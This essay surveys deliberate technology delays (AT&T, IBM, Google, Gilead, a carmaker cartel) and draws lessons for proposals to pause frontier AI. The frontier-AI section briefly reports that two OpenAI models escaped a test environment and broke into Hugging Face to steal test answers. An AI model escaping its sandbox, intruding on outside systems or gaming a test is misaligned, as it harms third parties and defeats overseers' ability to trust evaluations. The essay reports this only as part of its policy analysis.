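# Deliberate delays of new technologies and what they show about pausing frontier AI

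## Deliberate delay and the proposals to pause frontier AI

During the covid-19 pandemic, drug companies could have tested vaccines in human challenge trials, which deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had passed conventional trials and won approval. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, judged that challenge trials might have brought the vaccines into use more than a month sooner.

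The episode is a case of deliberate delay, meaning a choice by a firm, group of firms or regulator that makes a technology arrive, improve or spread later than it otherwise would. Such a choice can delay a technology at four stages. In research, an organisation drops an idea or stops others from pursuing it. In product quality, a firm sells a worse version than it knows how to make. At release, a finished product stays in the laboratory. In spread, the product is on sale, but a price, licence or rule keeps many would-be users from getting it. A restriction at one stage can also cause delay at another. Korzekwa writes that until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a roughly constant fraction. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of plants, builders had fewer chances to learn, and costs rose.

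Since 2023 a growing number of people, many of them inside AI companies, have proposed a pause, meaning a temporary stop to training, releasing or using more capable AI models. Past delays of other technologies are the closest thing to evidence on whether such a pause could hold. But most of the well-documented commercial delays were made for profit, while a pause would be meant to reduce danger.

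### Measuring a delay

The length of a delay is the time between when a technology would have arrived if nobody had held it back (its counterfactual date) and when it did arrive. Nobody can observe the counterfactual date.

Suppose a company builds a working prototype in 1990, shelves it, and starts selling the product in 2000. If engineers needed four years to turn the prototype into something a factory could make, the product could have gone on sale in 1994, so shelving it caused a delay of six years rather than ten. If the product also depended on a component that stayed too expensive until 1998, the delay is two years, though the company's memos might be the same in both cases.

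When companies compete, a pause by one of them can delay a technology by less than the length of the pause. Suppose company A would finish a product in March and company B would finish an equivalent one in June. If A stops work for a year, its product is twelve months late, but the public waits only three extra months because B's product still arrives in June. The three-month delay is the one that matters to anyone who wants to slow a dangerous technology.

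To estimate when a technology would have arrived without a restriction, researchers use internal launch plans, look at countries that did not impose the restriction, or extend an earlier trend. All three methods can mislead. For example, Korzekwa attributes a tenfold rise in American nuclear construction costs to safety oversight. But French costs also began rising after about 1970, though much more gradually, so something other than American regulation may have raised costs in both countries.

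### Which delays leave a record

Historians know about many commercial delays because lawsuits forced companies to disclose memos and minutes. These documents are often the best evidence of how a delay worked, but they are a poor guide to how often delays succeed. The record leaves out firms that quietly shelved an invention and were never sued. It also leaves out competitors who agreed to hold a product back but fell out within months, before they had done enough harm to prompt a lawsuit.

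In a hypothetical set of 100 secret agreements to slow a technology, 60 collapse in the first year, 25 succeed and stay secret, and 15 run for a decade before ending up in court. A historian working from the court files would find only those 15, all of which held for ten years, and might conclude that such agreements nearly always hold, even though 60 of the 100 failed within a year. The historian would also miss most of the successes and think such agreements much rarer than they were.

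People's memory of governments' decisions has a similar gap. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas pointed out that people remember the weapons states built and forget the ones they considered and dropped. When people do remember an abandoned project, they usually assume it would never have worked.

### Restraint over risk

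Maas's essay is one of two earlier surveys of technological restraint that bear on AI. His examples of long delay include mechanised sawmills in England, which inventors and investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, and the 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns. His examples of abandoned technologies include radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but nobody built. States considered or began some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

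Some governments held back because they thought a project would fail or cost too much, and others because of bureaucratic infighting. Maas finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion behind the decision in only a few cases, and those are the most like an AI pause. Some entries on his list may not be deliberate delays at all. He attributes the early decline of electric cars to a taste for touring and a view of petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries would explain it at least as well. He calls all the entries candidate cases, and concludes only that states and firms have held back more often than their interests would predict. He expects restraint to be harder with AI, because it came more easily in the past when a technology had no profitable uses along the way, a single institution owned it, or the public disliked it.

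The other survey comes from the research group AI Impacts, where Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in more depth. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what restraint cost in each case.

| Case | Estimated value forgone | Starting point | What held the technology back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974, the first proposal | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
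| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it |
| Human challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives for covid-19 | 1974, when a US law created ethics review boards | Boards take blame for harm and get little credit for speed |

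Korzekwa, who drew the lessons from Heninger's work, warns that his write-up sounds more confident than he is. His main doubt is whether companies would have captured much of the value of the technologies they held back. Society would have gained enormously from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might not have, so companies may have had far less incentive to proceed than the table suggests. With that caveat, he concludes that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules back them, and that scientists have most influence early on. The geoengineering taboo lasted until 2006, when the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on cooling the planet with aerosols. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

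He is wary of applying this to AI. The geoengineering taboo worked on a young field, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI and companies expect to capture much of its value. A half-built reactor is also easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. And if a single powerful system could endanger everyone, stopping most builders, as nuclear regulation did, would not be enough.

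AI Impacts counts a case as a resisted temptation only when the feared harm would not soon fall on the person deciding. When a firm shelves an invention to protect its existing sales, it keeps the benefit, and the customers who would have bought the better product bear the loss. Such a firm needs no outside pressure and can be expected to keep delaying for as long as that is profitable. But someone who holds back because of risk gives up money for a benefit that goes mostly to other people, and has a new reason to resume each time a rival moves ahead. In the AI Impacts cases, opponents, voters or review boards supplied the pressure to hold back. An AI pause could involve both motives, since a company that sincerely fears its technology might also profit from a rule that keeps smaller rivals from catching up.

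### Frontier AI and what a pause could stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they have competitors in China. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the two main stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Training takes compute, the computing power of large clusters of chips, and staff to write the code, keep the machines running and choose experiments. When staff find better methods, the same capability needs less compute, which specialists call algorithmic progress.

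AI models now do much of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. To test how well models do it, Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had led a project off course, showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If models could do all of this without humans,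 they could design and train their own successors, which the field calls recursive self-improvement.

A pause could therefore stop three different things, and stopping one leaves the others running:

- **Training.** The developer starts no larger model, but its existing models can go on finding better methods, so the next training run starts from a stronger position. Critics call the potential that builds up in this way overhang.
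- **Release.** Customers wait while the developer goes on using the model itself, including to build the next one.
- **Use in AI research.** The developer may finish a model and even sell it, but may not put it to work on its successors for a set time.

In 2023, when AI wrote little of the labs' code, a ban on larger training runs would have addressed most of people's worries, but by 2026 it would not have.

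### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a pause that included all the key developers and that outsiders could verify, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. The laboratories and outside experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and products already on the market could continue, and suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it. It cited as a precedent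 the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for gene-splicing experiments after halting some of them.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter within a year. No laboratory paused, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote on the institute's behalf that the companies had if anything sped up. The institute had thought that the laboratories privately wanted to pause but feared their competitors, and that a joint commitment would let them all do so. But the letter had no mechanism for making one, so each company would have had to pause first and trust the others to follow. Support was also weaker than the number of signatures suggested. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Pause For Thought*, recalled that the organisers of a later debate on pausing could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause.

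Later proposals attached conditions to a pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers would do the same once notified. In October 2025, a group including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called on the leading laboratories to halt work on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly backed it (Fortune, 2025). Their statement has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures.

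Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and that Anthropic expected to do so if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

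A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing AI progress to a chosen rate without stopping it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes it as controlling when AIs above a set level of capability get built. The signatories wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to do it together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" and wanted the option of one.

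The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day. In a saved copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and 267 were anonymous. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories were a small share of all staff, with one count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* putting them at 9.8% of Anthropic, 3.3% of OpenAI and 1.9% of Google DeepMind, based on LinkedIn headcounts. But some were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

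The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* collected the main objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky thought the signatories could just stop, since the companies were theirs. But if Anthropic alone stopped for a year, the world would gain only the time its closest competitor needed to catch up, which is why the signatories wanted a common arrangement. That does not answer Catalini's question, which depends on whether China would join and whether anyone could check its compliance. Other critics suspected large companies of wanting rules that would shut out smaller ones. The statement could not settle this, because both sincere and self-interested companies could have signed it. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research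 Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that the text played down the risk of human extinction.

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further than the statement he had signed. It proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

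## Dominant firms that shelved their own inventions

A company that slows its own work out of caution usually gives up money, but a firm with a profitable old product may earn more by waiting. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in 1962. Suppose the firm expects to earn 80 from its current product and could spend 50 to develop a better one worth 100. Its customers would switch to the new product, so the firm would gain only 20, less than the 50 it spent. A newcomer with no existing sales to lose would gain the full 100 and come out 50 ahead, so only the newcomer invests. Economists call the incumbent's smaller gain the replacement effect, because its new product replaces its own sales.

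Arrow's incumbent keeps its profit of 80 if it does nothing. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analyzed the case where a newcomer could launch the better product first. The two firms would then compete on price, and the newcomer might earn 60 while the incumbent's profit falls to 20. Being first is therefore worth 80 to the incumbent, the difference between earning 100 and earning 20, but only 60 to the newcomer, so the incumbent will spend more to win. This holds whenever one seller would earn more than two competing sellers would earn between them, which is usually the case.

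The incumbent has a cheaper option if it can patent the better product. With the same figures, it could spend 5 on a patent that kept the newcomer out and protect the whole 80. It would still have no reason to spend 50 to bring the product to market.

In *Captured Innovation* (2025), Showalter and Edelson argue that dominant technology firms behave much as Arrow predicted. They say these firms keep inventing but withhold the results for as long as they can, then release them in a form tied to the old product. They cite Mitsuru Igami's 2017 study of hard disk drive makers as evidence that incumbents bring out new products less readily than newcomers, for fear of cutting into their own sales. Both want stronger antitrust enforcement, and Showalter worked in the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division at the time of publication. Their article is also the main source here on IBM and Google,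 so its claims about motives need checking against more ordinary explanations.

### The Bell System's answering machine

AT&T ran the Bell System, which carried nearly all American telephone calls, and its engineers worked at Bell Labs. Their work on recording calls followed that of the Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen, who patented a magnetic steel-wire recorder in 1898. According to Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000), he marketed a version in the United States from 1903 for dictation and telephone messages, but it failed. In the 1930s Clarence Hickman and his colleagues at Bell Labs built recorders that used a narrow steel tape, which a user could erase and reuse immediately. By 1934 they had a working answering machine.

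AT&T did not sell its answering machine. According to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*, executives greeted the machine "with horror" because they thought easy recording would destroy the sense of privacy on the telephone and reduce business. Smithsonian Magazine, reporting the historian Mark Clark's research, quotes a warning that even a reasonable chance of a recorder on the line would greatly restrict use of the telephone. AT&T and its federal regulator also forbade customers to connect other firms' answering machines. In 1936 AT&T introduced a substitute it controlled, a service that forwarded customers' calls to a live operator at a switchboard leased from AT&T.

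The first magnetic answering machines went on sale in the United States in 1953, about 19 years after Hickman built his. Smithsonian Magazine puts the suppression at more than half a century, which makes sense only if the count starts around the time of Poulsen's machine, decades before Bell had one to shelve. Even 19 years probably overstates the delay that shelving caused. Steel tape was heavy and expensive, the war occupied the electronics industry, and American manufacturers got cheap coated plastic tape only after 1945, when engineers brought recorders home from Germany. If an affordable machine could have gone on sale around 1948, the delay was closer to five years.

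AT&T's ban on other firms' answering machines may have done more harm than its decision to shelve Hickman's. Machines that used phonograph technology had been available since the early 1920s, but AT&T's opposition confined them to the private telephone systems of large firms. Immature technology can't explain why small businesses went without them for some 30 years. Clark's survey of American audio engineering also attributes the slow growth of magnetic recording in the United States to social and economic factors.

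The case fits Arrow's arithmetic only loosely, because an answering machine doesn't replace a telephone. AT&T's executives thought the machines would reduce calls. They were probably wrong, since a recorded message often leads to a return call, but no competitor could sell the machines to the public and show this.

AT&T did face competitors in data networks. Packet switching breaks data into small chunks so that many users can share a line, while AT&T made its money by leasing whole lines and charging by the minute. In 1971 the US government offered to let AT&T manage ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but AT&T declined because the network did not fit its business strategy. According to Showalter and Edelson, a new company, Telenet, won approval for a public packet network in 1974. AT&T applied to build one in 1978 and launched it in 1982. The service was unreliable and cost several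 times as much as rival services, and AT&T shut it down in 1986. An incumbent under threat has a strong incentive to move fast, as Gilbert and Newbery showed, but it may lose the ability to do so after years of staying out of a technology.

### IBM after System/360

IBM introduced System/360 in 1964 as a family of computers, from very small to very large, built to one design. Until then, a program written for one machine generally would not run on another. System/360 made most of IBM's earlier products obsolete, and it was an enormous success. The company's annual earnings rose from $431 million in 1964 to $934 million in 1969.

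IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., said the company could not go through another announcement "where we obsolete virtually our entire installed revenue base at one time". He made it a policy never to announce a technology that would take up more than 25 percent of IBM's production. The rule limited the size of each step but did not restrict research, so it was closer to pacing than to a pause.

Showalter and Edelson connect this attitude to IBM's retreat from major software development for nearly a decade, when its researchers kept proposing ideas that the company would not turn into products. Their clearest example is the relational database, which stores information in linked tables. The IBM researcher Edgar Codd published the idea in 1970, but IBM did not sell a product based on it for about a decade. The company that became Oracle began building one from the published idea in 1977 and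 was selling it by 1979, so customers could buy a relational database before IBM offered one. Because engineers also needed years to make such databases fast enough to use, IBM's caution may have delayed them by a few years at most.

Watson gave two reasons for his rule. One concerned replacement, and the other was that he did not want to commit a very large part of IBM's production to a new technology all at once. System/360 had badly strained IBM's factories and programmers, and any manufacturer might have set a limit after such a launch. IBM had not given up on large changes. In the early 1970s it worked on Future Systems, a project meant to replace its whole line of computers, which it cancelled in 1975.

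IBM's pricing held back other companies' software as well. The company charged one price for the computer, programs, training and support, so its customers had little reason to buy a program from anyone else. IBM's lawyers concluded that this bundling would not survive a court challenge, and in late 1968 the company announced that it would sell the parts separately, hoping to avoid a government lawsuit. The Justice Department sued anyway in 1969 and did not drop the case until 1982. IBM kept to its plan because reversing it would have hurt its defence in that case and in several private suits.

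To sell software separately, IBM's engineers had to divide it into modules with documented connections between them, which let outsiders write programs that worked with IBM's. By 1980 the United States had more than 6,000 software companies, with $2.7 billion in sales of packaged software. Applied Data Research, an independent software company, won the first software patent in 1968 and later sued IBM. Showalter and Edelson's article mentions it, although they write that to their knowledge no such company existed that year. Some of the growth would have come without the lawsuits, as more businesses bought computers. Still, IBM had a strong reason to keep bundling and gave it up under legal threat, so on this point the case for enforcement is good.

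IBM employees weakened the delay by leaving to start their own companies. Gene Amdahl, chief architect of System/360, left in 1970 to make computers compatible with IBM's. After IBM cancelled their project, five engineers in Germany left and founded SAP, which became the largest software company outside the United States.

### Google before ChatGPT

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Earlier models processed text in sequence, which made training slow. A transformer can learn from many parts of a text at once, so developers can spread training over thousands of chips. Google released a transformer model called BERT in 2018. In 2020 it trained a more capable successor, LaMDA, and kept improving it without releasing it to the public.

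OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's senior executives saw it as a threat to the company's existence and called in the co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from daily work. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, only four months later, in March 2023. It must have done most of the technical work already, so immature technology is a weak explanation for the last part of its delay in releasing a chatbot.

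According to news reports from the time, Google's leaders feared that a chatbot would harm the company's reputation. Showalter and Edelson infer another motive from Google's position. Google already had most of the search market, so a chatbot could win few new users and might draw existing ones away from the pages where Google sold advertisements. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, which corresponds to the 80 in Arrow's example.

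Google had good reason to fear for its reputation. Language models state falsehoods with confidence, and Google's advertisement for its Bard chatbot in February 2023 included an error about a space telescope. Investors wiped about $100 billion off the value of Google's parent company in a day. But the two motives are hard to separate, because a good reputation is also an advantage that incumbents have over newcomers. OpenAI risked less by releasing an unreliable chatbot in 2022 because few people relied on OpenAI for facts. Either motive would have led Google to wait until a rival moved, so the timing doesn't help distinguish them.

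Google published the transformer design and made BERT publicly available, and its competitors built on both. This counts against the idea that Google set out to protect search. Showalter and Edelson reply that captured innovation happens at the stage when a firm turns research into products, or declines to. They point out that Google soon built its new models into its existing products, including search from May 2024. Google may have done so only because those products already had many users.

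Google kept training its models and delayed only their release. The delay was short, at about three years from the first version of LaMDA, and ChatGPT came out within two or three years of that version. The early LaMDA may not have been fit for public use, which would make the delay even shorter. Google also lost staff over the delay. The lead engineers on LaMDA quit in frustration in 2021, and everyone who wrote the transformer paper had left by 2023.

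### Gilead's second HIV drug

The Gilead case is documented in the most detail because lawyers for patients obtained the company's internal memos. Gilead has held exclusive rights to HIV medicines based on tenofovir since 1991. US regulators approved its first version, known as TDF, in October 2001. TDF has helped save millions of lives, but a small percentage of patients developed kidney and bone problems. A newer version, tenofovir alafenamide or TAF, delivers tenofovir to its target cells more efficiently, so patients can take a lower dose and less of the drug leaks into the bloodstream.

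Gilead tested TAF in a 14-day trial of 30 people, giving 20 of them TAF and 10 the older drug, TDF. In 2004 it stopped developing TAF and announced that the drug was not different enough from TDF. It resumed development in 2010 and won approval in November 2015, two years before the patent on TDF expired.

A July 2023 New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, described Gilead's internal documents. In 2002 an employee drew up a timeline for bringing TAF to market in 2006. The next year, according to the minutes of a meeting, executives worried that a fast launch would "ultimately cannibalize" the growing market for TDF. Norbert Bischofberger, then head of research, told analysts to study TAF as a way of extending the company's patents. In a September 2003 memo, the analysts described a plan to launch TAF in 2015 as a replacement for TDF. They calculated that, in the best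 case, the plan would bring in more than $1 billion a year in profit between 2018 and 2020.

Gilead denies that it delayed the drug for profit. Its lawyers cite a 2004 memo estimating that a 2008 launch would add $1 billion in revenue over six years, and argue that a company out for profit would have hurried. In court, Gilead added that it would have gone "all-in on TAF" if the trial had shown a meaningful improvement. Since the trial had not, it argued, a launch would only have taken sales from TDF. Here the incumbent itself is making Arrow's argument, and the two sides dispute how much better Gilead thought the new drug was.

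The 2004 memo supports Gilead's case less than its lawyers suggest, because it compared an early launch with selling TDF alone, while the plan from 2003 was to launch late. Discounted to 2004 at 10 percent a year, the $1 billion from an early launch, spread over 2008 to 2013, is worth about $550 million. The $1 billion a year from a late launch, over 2018 to 2020, is worth about $720 million. The comparison is rough, because the late-launch figure is a best case and measures profit, while the early-launch figure measures revenue. Still, a company that cared only about money could reasonably have chosen to wait.

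The main rival explanation for the delay is that Gilead doubted the drug itself. *The Perils of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Epstein, 2025), a think-tank paper, disputes that TAF was clearly safer in 2004. The patients' lawyers concede that the data Gilead had then would not have won approval, and only about a third of drugs in mid-stage trials go on to the final stage. In some of its own documents, Gilead treated the two versions as similar in safety. Experts told the New York Times that for most people the risks and benefits are about equal, since TAF can cause weight gain and raise cholesterol, but the World Health Organisation discourages TDF for people with brittle bones or kidney disease. Gilead's executives may well have had honest doubts about TAF. Still, the company planned in 2003 to launch it in 2015 and then did so, which is unusually direct evidence that profit shaped the schedule.

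The delay was between six and nine years. It was nine by the employee's timeline and seven by the 2004 memo. Development took about five years once Gilead resumed it, so without the stop in 2004 the drug might have arrived in 2009, six years earlier than it did. No competitor could shorten the wait, because only Gilead could sell drugs based on tenofovir, but the approaching end of the patent did shorten it. Gilead's patents on TAF run until at least 2031, and in 2023 one of its TAF drugs had a list price of $26,000 a year, while generic copies of its predecessor cost less than $400.

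In June 2024 Gilead (2024) announced an agreement in principle to pay up to $40 million to about 2,625 patients suing in federal court, roughly $15,000 each, without admitting liability. A larger group sued in California state court, where an appeals court let their negligence claims go ahead in January 2024. The state's supreme court reversed that decision on 3 August 2026. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported that the vote was six to one and that the ruling ended the claims of an estimated 24,000 patients. Gilead (2026) said the court had directed judgment in its favour on all claims in the state litigation.

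Justice Groban (2026), writing for the majority in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, held that a drugmaker owes patients no duty of care when deciding whether to keep developing a possibly safer drug that hasn't yet had large-scale testing. He reasoned that a company can't foresee the harm from stopping so early, and that juries would judge research decisions with hindsight. The court did not decide why Gilead stopped developing the drug, TAF. In dissent, Justice Evans objected that the majority had given drugmakers immunity even when they knowingly delay a safer drug for profit, and thought its reasoning would also protect them after final trials. Gibson Dunn, in *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, reads the ruling more narrowly, as depending heavily on how little testing TAF had gone through. On either reading, a drugmaker in California that drops a better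 product early now runs little risk of losing a negligence suit over it.

### What an AI company might want to protect

Among the frontier AI companies, Google has the most obvious old product to protect. It earns a great deal from search advertising, and a model that answers questions directly can replace a search. But Google can't keep its search users by delaying AI, because they would go to other companies' chatbots. It has been putting AI answers into search since 2024. Meta earns its money from advertising on social networks, which a better language model doesn't obviously replace.

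OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, so their old product is the previous model. As in Arrow's example, each new release takes customers from the one before. But if either company held a release back, many of those customers would soon move to a competitor with a better model, so a company that waited alone would not keep the 80. Like Google after ChatGPT's release, both companies have a profit motive to hurry.

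AT&T and Gilead could hold a product back for years because customers had no alternative. IBM and Google lost control of the timing because Codd's idea and the transformer had been published for anyone to use. A company that delays a technology because it is dangerous faces the same limit. It could count on a long delay only if it had something its competitors could not build or buy, and several companies can now build frontier models.

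Competing AI companies could profit from waiting together. Suppose two companies each earn 80 from their current models, and each could spend 50 on a successor. If only one builds, it takes most of the market and earns 150, or 100 after its costs, while the other earns 20. If both build, neither gains an advantage, so each still earns 80 and keeps 30 after costs. If neither builds, each keeps the full 80. Both would be better off if both waited, but each makes more by building, regardless of what the other does. Neither therefore has a financial reason to wait without an agreement that binds them both.

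## Cartels that slowed technical competition

Companies that would all profit from waiting can try to agree to wait. Competitors who agree to limit competition form a cartel. Most cartels fix prices or divide up customers, but a few have restricted the quality of their members' products or the timing of improvements. This saves members the cost of a technical race. Members may also want to move together when a government might require an improvement, because once one firm sells it, officials can see that the others could too.

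Each cartel member could still earn more by launching a new technology alone, and the others couldn't sue it for doing so, because courts don't enforce cartel agreements. The usual deterrent is the profit that member would lose later, once the others stopped holding back too.

### When restraint pays

Suppose two firms agree to hold back a better product, and each earns 10 a year while they do. If one firm launches the product alone, it earns 25 that year. Its competitor then launches as well, the agreement ends for good, and both earn 5 a year. Compared with keeping the agreement, the firm that cheats gains 15 once and loses 5 in every later year.

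The choice depends on how much weight, w, the firm gives next year's profit relative to this year's. If w is 0.9, the firm values 100 next year as much as 90 today, and 100 the year after as much as 81. A loss of 5 in every later year adds up to 5 × (w + w² + w³ + …), which equals 5w ÷ (1 − w). The firm keeps its word if that loss is at least 15, which means 5w ≥ 15 − 15w, so w must be at least 0.75.

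For any set of profits, the condition is:

weight on next year's profit ≥ (defection profit − restraint profit) ÷ (defection profit − profit after collapse)

With 25, 10 and 5, that is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75.

The weight a firm gives next year's profit depends on its patience and on how likely it thinks the agreement is to last. A firm may value next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's but see a one-in-five chance that a new law or an outside competitor will wreck the agreement before then. Its weight is then about 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is below the required 0.75, so it will cheat. Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If a firm could cheat for two years before the others noticed, the square of the weight would have to reach 0.75, which takes a weight of about 0.87.

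Large cartels are harder to hold together. Suppose the members split 100 a year equally while they hold back, a member who cheats takes the whole 100 for one year, and nobody earns anything after that. With two members, each earns 50 a year, so cheating brings no gain if they value each year's earnings at least 50% as much as the previous year's. With ten members, each earns only 10 a year, and that figure rises to 90%.

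If cartel members can fine a firm that cheats, they can punish it without ending the agreement. In the first example, a fine of 20 due a year later cancels out the 15 a firm gained by cheating if the firm gives next year's money a weight of 0.75, since 20 × 0.75 = 15.

The two AI companies that each earned 80 by waiting, 100 by building alone and 30 when both built would need a weight of only 0.29 to meet the condition if they faced the same choice every year. This assumes that the company left behind can catch up a year later. If the first company's new model sped up its own research so much that its competitor never caught up, building alone might be worth 1,000, and the required weight would rise to 0.95.

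Even when the condition holds, the firms may fail to agree. It means only that an agreement, once made, could last.

### US carmakers and smog devices

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that unburned fuel from cars was a main ingredient of Los Angeles smog. American carmakers handed the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built nearly 99% of the country's cars and trucks. In 1955 the carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let them use each other's pollution-control patents royalty-free. *Before the Muskie Act*, on the history site Ate Up With Motor, lists eleven vehicle manufacturers and three suppliers as signatories.

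Sharing patents can speed up a technology, and a Chrysler vice president said in April 1955 that the industry would solve the problem of vehicle air pollution sooner by working together. But according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1973), the companies sharing patents also agreed not to release development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented. The court noted that the patent-sharing agreement was not illegal by itself.

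Most of the detailed evidence comes from a confidential Justice Department memo that recommended criminal charges. Representative Phillip Burton published it in the Congressional Record (1971). The memo gives the prosecutors' side, and its claims were never tested at trial, but it quotes the companies' own documents at length.

The memo argues that sharing everything left no company with a reason to spend much on research. Car buyers would not pay extra for cleaner exhaust, and a company that found a good device had to give it to its competitors. A Du Pont manager who dealt with the carmakers wrote in 1962 that their only incentive was to "just barely solve the problem at the minimum cost". Outside inventors faced a similar problem, because once one carmaker had licensed an invention, the others could license it at the same royalty. An inventor's first deal therefore capped the royalty on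 all later ones.

A carmaker could still gain good publicity and sales to local governments by going first. Ford won national attention in 1957 for an experimental exhaust catalyst, which annoyed General Motors and Chrysler. In January 1958 the association's engineering committee reaffirmed that the industry would announce any smog device jointly and adopt it on the same date.

#### The crankcase valve

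In 1959 General Motors engineers reported that much of the pollution escaped from the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft, rather than the tailpipe. A simple valve could feed the fumes back into the engine. Some trucks, taxis and military vehicles already had one, and the association estimated that it would cost customers about $10. The 1955 agreement did not cover crankcases, so General Motors could have introduced the valve without the other members. Instead the members extended it to crankcases in 1960, and all fitted the valve to their 1961 models in California.

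Fifteen states later alleged, in State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), that the carmakers agreed in 1961 to keep the valve off cars sold elsewhere until the 1963 model year. Documents in the memo support the claim that they could have fitted it a year earlier. In a January 1961 poll, American Motors and Studebaker-Packard were willing to fit the valve to all their 1962 cars. A Ford engineer saw no obstacle, and Chevrolet's chief engineer wrote that his division could do it if General Motors required it but "would not willingly do so". No company went ahead. According to an American Motors letter, the association's directors agreed on 6 December 1961 to make the valve standard on 1963 models.

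The carmakers might have waited even without an agreement. In August 1961 the federal health secretary, Abraham Ribicoff, threatened to ask for legislation unless they promised to fit the valve nationwide by the 1964 model year, and they chose a date a year earlier than that. According to Ate Up With Motor, Ford took the valve off most of its cars during the 1964 model year in states that did not require it. A company that removed a $10 device when it could might not have hurried to install one in 1962. The agreement probably delayed the valve by one model year at most, and by less for any company that would have waited anyway.

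#### California and the outside device makers

Exhaust devices were more expensive, and California's law gave the carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their progress on them. Under a 1960 statute, the state's exhaust limits would not apply to new cars until one year after a state board had certified two devices that met them.

Chrysler came closest to acting on its own. By March 1962 its engineers had concluded that they could meet the limits with a leaner fuel mixture and different spark timing. According to the memo, one of them had already told Du Pont that Chrysler did not seek certification because the rest of the industry would punish it. When Chrysler announced that November that it would test the system on production cars, an American Motors letter relayed one interpretation of General Motors' response: "we will completely submerge you, publicity-wise". General Motors spent far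 more on smog research than anyone else, so it could have carried out such a threat.

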